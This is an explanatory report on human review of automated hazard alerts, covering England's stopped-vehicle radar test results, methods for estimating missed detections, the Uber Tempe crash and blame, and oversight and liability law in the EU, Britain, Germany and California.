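National Highways had the radar in place on every existing all lane running motorway by September 2022, six months early. The Office of Rail and Road said the speed of the rollout had left little chance to apply lessons along the way. Tests on 17 stretches of motorway produced poor results.

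| | Requirement | Range across five regions | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | At least 80% | 59.6% to 79.6% | 67.5% |
| False-alert share | Below 15% | 63.8% to 83.5% | 74.8% |
| Time to detect | 20 seconds at most | 15.7 to 64.8 seconds | 47.6 seconds |

The false-alert share had been under 9% in the M25 trial, but the two figures used different definitions. The trial counted an alert for a vehicle in congestion as true. National Highways told the regulator that the later tests counted an alert for a stopped vehicle as false if the vehicle needed no action, for example when a car was in queuing traffic or a driver stopped and then set off again.

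Those alerts took up operators' time regardless of how the evaluators labelled them. National Highways said hundreds of alerts could arrive in a short burst and overwhelm the control room. Between April and August 2022, operators classified fewer than 70% of alerts within 90 seconds, against a target of 95%.

The Office of Rail and Road considered this less critical than the radar's performance, since it did not directly affect the safety benefit. The automatic signs partly support that view, because they warn drivers before anyone has looked at a camera. But about one sign in ten was out of service at the time, and a general warning protects drivers much less than closing the lane.

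### The 2023 repairs and the tests

By June 2023 National Highways had installed software fixes on all these roads. The fixes improved the radar's performance and filtered out repeated alerts from queues. The results since then look far better. The 2025 figures come from the Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (March 2026).

| Test year | Schemes tested | Detection rate | False-alert share | Average time to detect |
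|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 67.5% | 74.8% | 47.6 seconds |
| 2023 | 21 | 89% | 6% | 12.2 seconds |
| 2024 | 12 | 86% | 6% | 12.9 seconds |
| 2025 | 25 | 85% | 5% | 16.2 seconds |

National Highways changed its test method at the same time as the software, so the first two rows are not directly comparable. Both methods use recorded footage from a 24-hour period on each scheme. The new method excludes "unverified" cases, in which the footage doesn't show everything required for the test, such as the moment the vehicle stopped.

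The Office of Rail and Road challenged National Highways to show that the fixes, rather than the new method, had produced the improvement. National Highways then applied both methods to data from three schemes, before and after the fixes. Detection, false alerts and speed all improved under both methods. This is good evidence that the software helped, but nobody repeated the comparison on the other schemes, so the size of the national improvement is uncertain.

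### The alerts nobody could verify

The 2023 tests excluded 3,286 of 3,850 alerts (85%) as unverified, leaving a sample of 564. That percentage may be too high, because the 2023 assessment describes the 564 as alerts, while the Office of Rail and Road later described them as stopped-vehicle events, and one event can trigger several alerts. A detection rate only makes sense if it is based on events, since a vehicle that the radar misses raises no alert. In 2024, when the regulator published the figures in more detail, 62% of alerts were unverified.

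Requiring footage of the moment when a vehicle stopped discards a lot of data, but it largely avoids a bias towards detected vehicles. Operators turn a camera towards a vehicle because the radar has raised an alert, so a test that included every vehicle found this way would contain many detected vehicles and few missed ones. Footage of the stop itself exists only if the camera was already pointing at the right place. The sample may still be skewed, because cameras may usually point at some places more than others. About 80% of the events tested in 2023 were in emergency areas.

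National Highways reported a detection rate of 89% in both live lanes and emergency areas. The live-lane sample contained only 112 events, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

The company later examined the unverified events and found that the radar had detected 69 (95%) of the 73 that the company could assess in 2024. The Office of Rail and Road took this as further evidence that the published rates were representative. The evidence is weak because these events are the most likely to be affected by the camera bias. If an alert prompted the operator to turn the camera, the radar had already detected the vehicle. Neither sample could include a car that stopped out of view and raised no alert.

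The exclusions matter more for false alerts. When an operator turns a camera and sees an empty road, the vehicle may have left or may never have existed, so the evaluators exclude the alert. Of 2,180 alerts in 2024, they verified 828 and found 49 of them false, which gives the published 6%. They linked another 378 to a stopped vehicle despite the poor footage, leaving 974 unexplained. The false-alert share could therefore be anywhere from about 2%, if all the unexplained alerts were real, to 47%, if none were. The upper figure is unlikely, because the regulator's staff saw far fewer false alerts when they visited a control centre in 2023 than on a similar visit the year before. But the data alone are not enough to show that the system met the 15% limit.

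### Weak stretches of road

The radar performs worse on some stretches of motorway than the national average. In 2024, four of the 12 schemes missed the detection target. On one part of the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, the radar detected 18 of 26 stopped vehicles, or 69%. On the M62 between junctions 10 and 12, 19% of verified alerts were false.

In 2025, 13 of the 75 individual results missed their targets. The M1 between junctions 28 and 30 missed its targets for both detection and speed. The stretch between junctions 13 and 16 had a detection rate of 76%, its third year running below 80%. The Office of Rail and Road said all the failures were close to the target and saw no underlying problem with the wider system.

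Chance could explain a single bad result. With 26 vehicles in the sample, a scheme with a true detection rate of 86% would fall below 80% about once in seven tests. If each year's sample was similar in size, the probability of three failures in a row would be about 1 in 300. With 25 schemes on the network, one such run could happen by chance, but a problem at that site is more likely.

National Highways blamed individual equipment faults there in both 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the Office of Rail and Road found that the company had repaired only 65% of radar faults within its 48-hour limit, and that the average fault lasted more than five days. The company also had no reliable way to detect when vegetation had started to block a radar beam.

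The other equipment in the chain has also had delays. A programme to renew cameras, signs, signals and queue detectors on these motorways is more than a year late, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance 2025 to 2026* (2026), published in July. The assessment also reports that National Highways cleared 89.3% of motorway incidents within an hour, against a target of 86%. That figure covers incidents of every kind on all its motorways, so it is weak evidence of how quickly operators respond to the radar.

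### Did fewer false alerts cost detections?

A stricter threshold usually reduces false alerts but increases misses. On the three schemes where National Highways made like-for-like comparisons, both improved. This was possible because the fixes did more than change a threshold. Better processing of the radar signal can separate real vehicles from reflections, and removing repeat alerts about the same queue causes no misses.

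Between 2023 and 2025 the false-alert share fell from 6% to 5%, but detection also fell, from 89% to 85%, and the average time to detect rose by four seconds. This is a slight reason for caution, but different schemes took part each year and the changes are small, so the changes may be unrelated.

The queue filter could lead operators to miss breakdowns, a risk that the tests don't measure. It suppresses alerts when traffic slows to 40 mph or less, and the tests exclude vehicles stopped by congestion. If a car breaks down just as a queue forms, the operator may have to find it without an alert. The danger is lower in slow traffic, but it could rise again if the queue clears and the car is still there.

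National Highways told the regulator that a higher detection rate would also require a longer time to detect. Results from its own risk model suggest that a small gain in detection isn't worth a large sacrifice elsewhere. The estimated reduction in risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane is 51.8% if the system meets its requirements, and was 53.1% with 85% detection and data from two early schemes. The Office of Rail and Road found the model reasonable but recommended updating it with recent data.

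### Estimating what everyone missed

Reviewing all the camera footage is the most direct way to count misses, but it takes a lot of work. On the M25, evaluators reviewed more than 40 hours of footage for every vehicle they found that the radar should have detected but did not. People who watch that much empty road will also miss some vehicles. National Highways has tested software that finds stopped vehicles in recorded footage, which could make longer tests practical.

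Checking a random sample of dismissed findings takes less work. Suppose a detector dismisses 10,000 findings in a month, and a reviewer checks 500 at random and finds two real hazards. The best estimate is that the detector dismissed 40 real hazards that month, though the true number could plausibly be from 5 to about 140. However, the sample cannot include a car in a blind spot, because the radar recorded nothing to check.

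Comparing two sensors can give an estimate of the hazards that neither detected. Suppose sensor A finds 80 stopped vehicles, sensor B finds 70, and 60 vehicles appear on both lists. Together they found 90. B found 60 of A's 80 vehicles, or 75%. If B is just as good at finding the vehicles that A missed, its 70 finds are 75% of the total, so

total = 70 / 0.75 = (80 × 70) / 60 = 93.3

About 93 vehicles stopped, including about three that neither sensor detected. Sensor A therefore detected about 86% of the stopped vehicles. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

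The calculation depends on the sensors making unrelated errors. Suppose another 20 vehicles stopped where a parked lorry hid them from both sensors. The two lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 93, but the real total would be about 113 and A's detection rate only 71%. Brief stops also make the detection rate look higher than it is if both sensors tend to miss them.

Radar and cameras are a fairly good pair, since fog blinds a camera but affects radar much less. Breakdown companies' records and emergency calls could provide a third list. Someone has to remove the false alerts before comparing any lists. If eight of A's unmatched finds were reflections, the estimate would fall from 93 to 84.

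### Why the alert log hides misses

Engineers could use operators' verdicts on past alerts to tune the software, but those verdicts do not cover vehicles that the radar missed. The record in content moderation has the same gap.

Suppose 900 cars and 100 motorcycles stop in a year, and the system detects 90% of the cars and 40% of the motorcycles. The log contains 810 cars and 40 motorcycles. Engineers find a setting that removes hundreds of false alerts but also removes half of the motorcycle alerts. The number of real alerts in the log falls from 850 to 830, which could easily be mistaken for a year in which fewer vehicles stopped. Overall detection is still 83%, above the requirement, but the detection rate for motorcycles has fallen from 40% to 20%.

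This example is invented, but the gap it describes is plausible. The specification for the M25 trial required the radar to detect objects the size of a small car, and treated motorcycles as a possible future target. Similarly, if engineers make the radar less sensitive at the few marker posts that cause most false alerts, the log will not show how many real stops the radar then misses there.

New software therefore needs testing on footage chosen without reference to the alerts, with separate results for small vehicles, live lanes and known trouble spots.

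### What breast screening can add

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier, provides some of the best evidence that a risk score can direct reviewers' effort. When software decided which images needed a second radiologist, the radiologists did far fewer readings and found more cancers.

Screening programmes also have a way to count missed cases, which motorways lack. Doctors record interval cancers, which are found after a clear result and before the next screening, but a car that stops in a live lane for three minutes and drives away usually leaves no such record. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the group with software and 1.76 in the group without. The difference could be due to chance, but the large reduction in workload did not lead to a clear increase in missed cancers, which is reassuring.

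The trial supports giving risky cases more attention, but not dismissing low-scoring ones, because at least one radiologist examined every woman's images. Its results also provide no evidence about delay. A mammogram can wait for a second opinion, but a motorway operator who asks for one leaves a car in danger in the meantime. A queue on the M6 can also set off hundreds of alerts at once, and breast screening has no such surges.

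A road operator could run its own randomised trial by randomly assigning each week to one of two ways of routing alerts. It would have to review footage from both arrangements to count missed events, including those that raised no alert. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of live-lane stops missed, it would need about 435 live-lane stops under each arrangement. At the M25's rate, these would occur on one 13 km stretch in about six months.

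## Who is accountable when an alert is missed or misjudged

In the M25 trial, nearly half of the alerts cleared before an operator looked at them. Three operators shared the alerts alongside other work, so a manager would have struggled to identify who had missed a particular car. The accountable party is the person or organisation that must answer for an outcome, in law or inside the company. It is fairer for a company to settle who this is before an accident than afterwards.

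### Cause, duty and liability

"Who was responsible?" can mean who caused the outcome, who had the duty and power to prevent it, or who is liable, meaning a court or regulator can punish them or make them pay. These can be different people.

Suppose a motorway operator receives a correct alert about a stopped car but dismisses it because glare from the low sun hides the car on camera, and another driver then hits the car. The dismissal helped cause the crash. The operator had a duty to check the picture but could not see the car through the glare. A manager who had refused to pay for a second camera at that spot could have prevented the crash. Whether the operator, the manager or their employer is liable depends on the country's law and on what the injured driver can prove.

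Accident investigators usually look for causes and leave liability to others. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages, according to its report on a death in Tempe, Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The public may still take the board's "probable cause" as a finding of fault.

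### An owner for each decision

The reviewer's answer to an alert is the last of several decisions that affect the outcome. Each decision needs an owner named in advance. The job titles in this table are suggestions, and a small company might combine some of them.

| Decision | Possible owner | What the owner should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence thresholds | Head of safety | How many real hazards the system will probably dismiss |
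| Staffing | Operations director | Expected waiting times on an ordinary night and in a surge |
| Priority rule | Control room manager | Why one class of alert goes ahead of another |
| The single alert | Reviewer on duty | What was on the screen and why the answer was reasonable |
| Default action | Head of vehicle or track safety | What happens if one alert goes unanswered, and if hundreds do |
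| Changes to any of these | A senior executive outside operations | Who assessed the change, and when it expires or comes up for review |

Anyone held accountable for part of the review process must have the authority to change it. If a control room manager has to answer for late reviews but cannot hire anyone or reduce the number of alerts, the company is blaming that manager for delays they cannot prevent.

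Accountability for changes to the system needs to be assigned separately, because a sensible decision in one part can invalidate an assumption in another. If the head of safety lowers a threshold and doubles the number of alerts, the operations director's staffing plan no longer works, so both should have to approve the change.

Temporary changes can also outlast their purpose. Operators on the M62 sometimes left alerts suppressed after roadworks had finished, and Waymo was still using confirmation checks designed for a much smaller fleet when the power failed in San Francisco. An expiry date on each would have forced somebody to review it.

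### What the record must hold

The next table shows an invented record of one request for remote assistance. A robotaxi has stopped at night because its software cannot identify the open lane at some roadworks.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Software version | Driving software 8.2, assistance screen 3.1 |
| Score and threshold | 62% confidence that the left lane is open; the car needs 99% to continue alone |
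| What the reviewer saw | Saved copy of the screen, with the question "Is the left lane open?" |
| Times | Sent 02:14:09, opened 02:18:20, answered 02:18:55, car moved 02:19:02 |
| Decision | "Yes", without a request for another view |
| State of the desk | One reviewer on duty, five requests ahead of this one |
| Settings and owners | Night staffing cut from two to one on 1 March by the operations director; stop-and-wait default set by the head of vehicle safety |

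Because of the last two entries, the record shows that the request waited four minutes and 11 seconds in the queue and that the review took 35 seconds. Without them, it would show only that a named reviewer took almost five minutes to answer a simple question.

The software version matters because a company may update its models every few weeks. An investigator who runs the current version on old footage might get a different score from the one the reviewer saw.

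The saved picture should match what was on the reviewer's screen, including any blur or delay. In the Tempe case, Sheila Polk (2019), an Arizona county attorney who reviewed the evidence, wrote that the collision video probably did not show events accurately as displayed. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The NTSB later found that the streetlights lit the road well enough, although the video made it look dark. A remote reviewer's screen is easier to record than a driver's view through a windscreen, so companies have little excuse for not saving it.

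Companies should record what managers do too. Uber, which ran the Tempe test vehicle, told the NTSB that its managers spot-checked videos of its drivers, but it could not document how often because it kept only the records that noted an infraction. Its files therefore couldn't show whether managers had checked drivers who had no recorded infractions.

These records need to be kept for years. Arizona prosecutors charged the Tempe driver two and a half years after the crash, and the case ended almost three years after that.

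### Blame falls on the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people tend to blame the human operator closest to an automated system's failure, even when that operator had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it by absorbing the blame. Elish writes that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

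Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Early newspaper headlines blamed human error.

The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. A filter had been clogging for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it. Workers had also followed instructions to test valves in a way that saved time and money, and one test left valves closed that should have been open. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed, but objects to treating them as the whole explanation.

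The argument depends on how much control the operator had. It applies easily to the analyst who missed the bearing alert before the East Palestine derailment, since he was covering a whole railway alone and the procedure did not require an inspection. It applies less easily when the operator could have prevented the accident by doing the job as instructed.

### The test vehicle in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. In the driver's seat was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Uber relied on her to catch its software's mistakes, as other companies rely on people who review alerts remotely.

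In the NTSB's account, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was crossing the car's path. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had programmed the software to wait one second at that point before braking, to allow for a false alarm and give the driver time to take over. When the second ended, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber allowed emergency braking only if it could prevent a crash altogether. If it could not, the software would not make an emergency stop even when the driver did not respond.

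The car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. Even if the software had sounded an alarm as soon as it registered the emergency, and Vasquez had braked instantly, the car would have hit Herzberg, though more slowly. A driver could have avoided the collision only by noticing her earlier, which was possible because the car left a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to brake.

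Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for more than 26 seconds without a break. The NTSB found that her personal phone was there and was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers disputed part of this, saying that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone and that the show was playing on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If they were right, Uber's own messages were distracting her from the road.

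### What the company had decided

Uber's test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to note how the software behaved. About five months before the crash, the company gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made note-taking simpler, and that the change let it run more test vehicles. After the change, the driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague was there to notice a driver on the phone.

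Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Cameras recorded its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests, because the car's radar might interfere with Uber's own. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber had no safety plan that assigned responsibility for assessing risks. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. This person wanted more cars on the road but also had to judge whether running them with one driver was safe.

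| Party | NTSB's finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Probable cause: failed to watch the road because of her phone | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and too little protection against complacency | No criminal charge; a settlement with Herzberg's family |
| Arizona's transport department | Contributed through insufficient oversight of testing | A recommendation that the state review safety plans before allowing tests |

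The board also listed Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as a contributing factor.

Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. Polk replied in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in her letter, so it is unclear whether she thought Uber had done nothing criminal or that a case against a company would be too hard to prove. The case then went back to Maricopa County, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge in July 2023.

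### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Elish opens her article with the Tempe crash, and parts of the case fit her argument well. NHPR reported that Vasquez's lawyer told the judge Uber had failed to take precautions and that a crash was a matter of time with only one employee in the car. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, criticises the NTSB for naming the driver as the probable cause after accepting that people monitor automation badly. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in Arizona State University's law journal, raises the question of whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

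The timing partly answers that last question, because an attentive driver had at least two seconds to respond. Vasquez could see the road, had a brake pedal and knew that the company banned phones. Naming her as a cause was correct, because she had much more control over the outcome than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were working from misleading instruments.

The case for a moral crumple zone is stronger for punishment. Uber's changes after the crash show how much it could have done earlier. It put a second person back in the car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It also ran a simulation in which its newer software braked more than four seconds before the original impact, although a crash is easier to avoid when engineers know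 exactly how it happened.

Uber could have made most of these changes before the crash. It paid Herzberg's family and lost its permission to test in Arizona, but only Vasquez has a criminal record from the crash. Prosecutors treated her lapse as a crime, while safety investigators issued recommendations about the decisions that made such a lapse likely.

### When a reviewer should answer personally

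Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. There are good reasons to hold individuals to a duty like this. Other road users cannot protect themselves from a person who has agreed to watch for danger and then doesn't. If employees could always blame a weakness in the system, a company would find it hard to enforce even simple rules, and most employees, who are careful, would get the same reputation as the few who aren't.

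It is fair to place a personal duty on a reviewer who has enough time, the necessary information and the authority to act. Vasquez had all three. The East Palestine analyst lacked time and had little authority. It is too early to judge the Waymo agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, because the NTSB has not published what the agent could see.

European aviation law makes a similar distinction. Regulation 376/2014, on reporting safety incidents, defines a "just culture" as one in which employers do not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but do not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. One reason is that staff who expect punishment for honest mistakes stop reporting them, and the company then learns about a bad screen or a confusing question only after an accident.

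Planted test items can help a manager tell an honest mistake from carelessness. If competent reviewers miss 10% of planted hazards, a reviewer with the same miss rate who faces 20 real hazards in a year has an 88% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). A company that dismisses people for a single miss will eventually dismiss nearly everyone, in an order set mostly by luck. There is more reason to suspect carelessness when a reviewer misses 40% of the items that colleagues miss 10% of the time, or closes alerts without opening the picture.

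### Does a legal duty of human oversight protect people?

Many laws respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. In a study of 41 such policies for government algorithms, Ben Green (2022) argues that most people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. He concludes that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors "shirk accountability for algorithmic harms". For example, an agency can buy a flawed system, assign an official to oversee it and blame that official when the system fails.

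He proposes to move the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show with evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

Other researchers accept much of this diagnosis but are more hopeful about oversight. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. Johann Laux, writing about the EU's rules, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, and adding safeguards such as collective decisions and outside scrutiny.

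These positions all require proof that a particular arrangement works, so they differ less than they first appear to. Such proof is possible for transport alerts. A motorway operator with a camera can correct a radar's false alert, which is harder for an official who sees only a computer's prediction of how a defendant will behave. But the English tests measured the radar much more thoroughly than the operators. Green's proposal would require a road authority to publish how often its operators dismiss real hazards before relying on those operators.

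His second stage would suit only some transport decisions. The public could reasonably debate whether robotaxis should depend on a remote desk, but it could hardly vote on every threshold change. A slow approval process could also delay a repair that prevents accidents.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides the duty of human oversight between the provider of a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. That minimum is short compared with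 the legal proceedings that can follow a serious accident, which took more than five years to reach a sentence in the Tempe case.

The word "support" in Article 26 could matter most for a review desk. If a single reviewer receives more alerts than anyone could open, a regulator could argue that the employer has failed to provide that support, even though the reviewer has training and authority on paper. No court has yet had the chance to decide how many staff the requirement means.

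The Act lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic as high-risk. A camera system that uses machine learning to find stopped vehicles would probably qualify, but a radar or temperature sensor that follows fixed rules might not count as AI. These articles mostly don't apply to cars, trains and aircraft. Article 2 leaves those to the EU's existing product-approval laws, and the Commission is supposed to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules under those laws. Remote assistance for robotaxis therefore falls largely under vehicle law.

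These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Injured people can seek compensation under laws such as the new Product Liability Directive, but not under the AI Act. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive also covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Remote assistance might count as one of these, although a court could decide that a human agent's advice is an ordinary service and falls outside the directive.

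Under the directive, a court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption, but this would be hard without the log.

### Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the main responsibility on companies. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. If a vehicle makes journeys with nobody on board who could take over, a licensed operator must oversee them, including by detecting and responding to problems. Companies that break the rules can be fined or lose their authorisation, and it is a crime for them to withhold safety information from the regulator. A 2018 law requires the insurer to pay the victim first if a self-driving vehicle causes an accident.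 The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Act leaves many of the operator's duties to later regulations, so the details of staffing and response times depend on rules ministers write. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

Germany has gone furthest in describing the reviewer's job. Since 2021 its Road Traffic Act has required every driverless vehicle to have a natural person as its "technical supervisor". The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. When the vehicle signals that it cannot continue, the supervisor assesses the manoeuvre it proposes and decides whether to approve it. The supervisor must also switch off the automated driving without delay when the vehicle signals the need, and contact any passengers if it stops in a minimal risk condition. If the supervisor orders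 a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe stop.

The supervisor shares the risk with the vehicle's keeper, which for a robotaxi would normally be the fleet company. The keeper must ensure that the supervision takes place and store data about each intervention, including the software status and network connection quality. It is liable for injuries without proof of fault, up to €10 million per accident for driverless vehicles, and must buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. Of the laws compared here, this one most closely matches the reviewer's duties with the means to carry them out.

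### California's new staffing duty

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), closes a gap in California's current rules, which set time limits for answering emergency officials but none for answering the vehicles. Manufacturers will have to employ enough staff that remote workers are "able to immediately respond to all calls or incidents" for which someone requests their support. The clause doesn't mention requests from the vehicle's software, but "all calls or incidents" seems broad enough to include them.

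The Act does not define "immediately". As with the state's 30-second limit for emergency calls, no staffing level can guarantee an immediate response every time, so courts or the Department of Motor Vehicles will have to decide how long a wait is acceptable. The only stated exception covers a wider failure of the phone network outside the manufacturer's direct control, so a company could not use it to excuse a queue caused by understaffing.

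Manufacturers must also secure enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions identified in their hazard analysis. Each company therefore sets the figure it will later have to meet, and one that never considered a citywide power cut would secure too little capacity. GovBuddy's summary of the bill describes a minimum of one remote worker for every three vehicles, but that ratio does not appear in the signed text. It would have been a drastic change for Waymo, whose published figures work out at roughly 43 vehicles per agent on duty.

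The Act enforces the staffing duty weakly. A company faces civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation of the rules on technicians it must send to stranded vehicles, and up to $10,000 if a vehicle is still obstructing an emergency more than 30 minutes after an official has requested a technician. The Act sets no penalty for understaffing a remote desk. Instead, a robotaxi company must certify that it complies before the state will renew its permit or let it expand, so the company is the first to judge its own compliance. The certification requirement does not apply to heavy trucks.

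The reporting requirements have a similar gap. Companies must report every quarter on their technicians' response times and on events such as crashes and obstructions, and the state will publish a summary for each manufacturer. The required data does not include how long vehicles wait for a remote assistant.

The law's binding section is also narrower than its introduction. It applies only to remote drivers, who steer and brake in real time, whereas in the introduction the legislature declares that anyone who gives remote input to a moving vehicle must be in the United States because of signal delays. Waymo's agents in the Philippines give advice but do not drive, so they could apparently continue working from there.

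*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, a critique from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, points out that the state's regulator had already consulted on three versions of its own rules by February 2026. This was a fair objection to rigid requirements, but the regulator's rules still set no time limit for the vehicles' own requests.

California had also lacked a way to deal with traffic offences by driverless cars. Under a 2024 law, police officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see one break a traffic rule, CalMatters reports. The notice identifies the violation, so the state can build a record of each company's violations, whether the software or a remote agent's answer caused them.

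### One late answer under each set of rules

The company running the robotaxi in the roadworks example had cut its night desk from two reviewers to one. With the workload in the earlier staffing example, the cut raised the average wait from 11 seconds to 250. The company's target was to answer 95% of requests within 30 seconds. Suppose that three minutes after the car stopped, while its request was still in the queue, a motorcyclist rode into it and broke a leg.

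The reviewer did nothing wrong, because the request was not yet on the screen. The staffing cut and the decision to have the car stop in the lane and wait both helped cause the injury. The operations director had the power to prevent the long wait and could have predicted it with a simple calculation. The head of vehicle safety could have chosen a different default, such as pulling over after 30 seconds without an answer.

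| Rules | Who answers for the late response | Likely position of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| California, from July 2028 | The manufacturer breaches its staffing duty, which puts its permit at risk. The motorcyclist has to sue under ordinary injury law | Little risk |
| Germany | The keeper pays without proof of fault, up to the limit, and must explain why supervision was inadequate | Liable only if personally at fault |
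| Britain, once the Act is fully in force | The insurer probably pays the motorcyclist. The regulator can act against the licensed operator | Little risk |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer pays if the car, or a service it depended on, was defective | Outside the directive |
| EU AI Act | Probably nobody, because vehicle law applies | No duty under the Act |

These are interpretations of the rules applied to a simple case. A court would also consider how fast the motorcyclist was riding and whether the car had its hazard lights on.

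If the late alert came from an AI camera in a Dutch motorway control room, the AI Act would matter much more. From December 2027 the road authority would have to show that it had given its operator enough support, which would be difficult if the control room missed its own target on most alerts. The motorist would still have to seek compensation under Dutch liability law.

The product liability claim is the least certain, because a staffing cut is a management decision and the car behaved as designed. The motorcyclist's lawyer would probably do better to argue that it is a defective design to leave the car stopped in a live lane until an agent answers. That argument avoids the question of whether a human agent is part of the product.

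Apart from the AI Act, which probably doesn't apply, each of these laws holds the company or its insurer responsible before the person who cut the staff. That helps the motorcyclist, who needs someone able to pay, but it leaves only the company's own rules to make the operations director explain the decision, with the entry dated 1 March as the evidence.

The reviewer could also be held accountable if the record shows that they opened the request at 02:14:15, with nothing else waiting, and left it unanswered for four minutes to watch television. They would then have had the time, information and authority to act. The company would still have to compensate the motorcyclist in most of these places, but German law could make the reviewer liable too, and a prosecutor elsewhere might bring a case much like the one against Vasquez.
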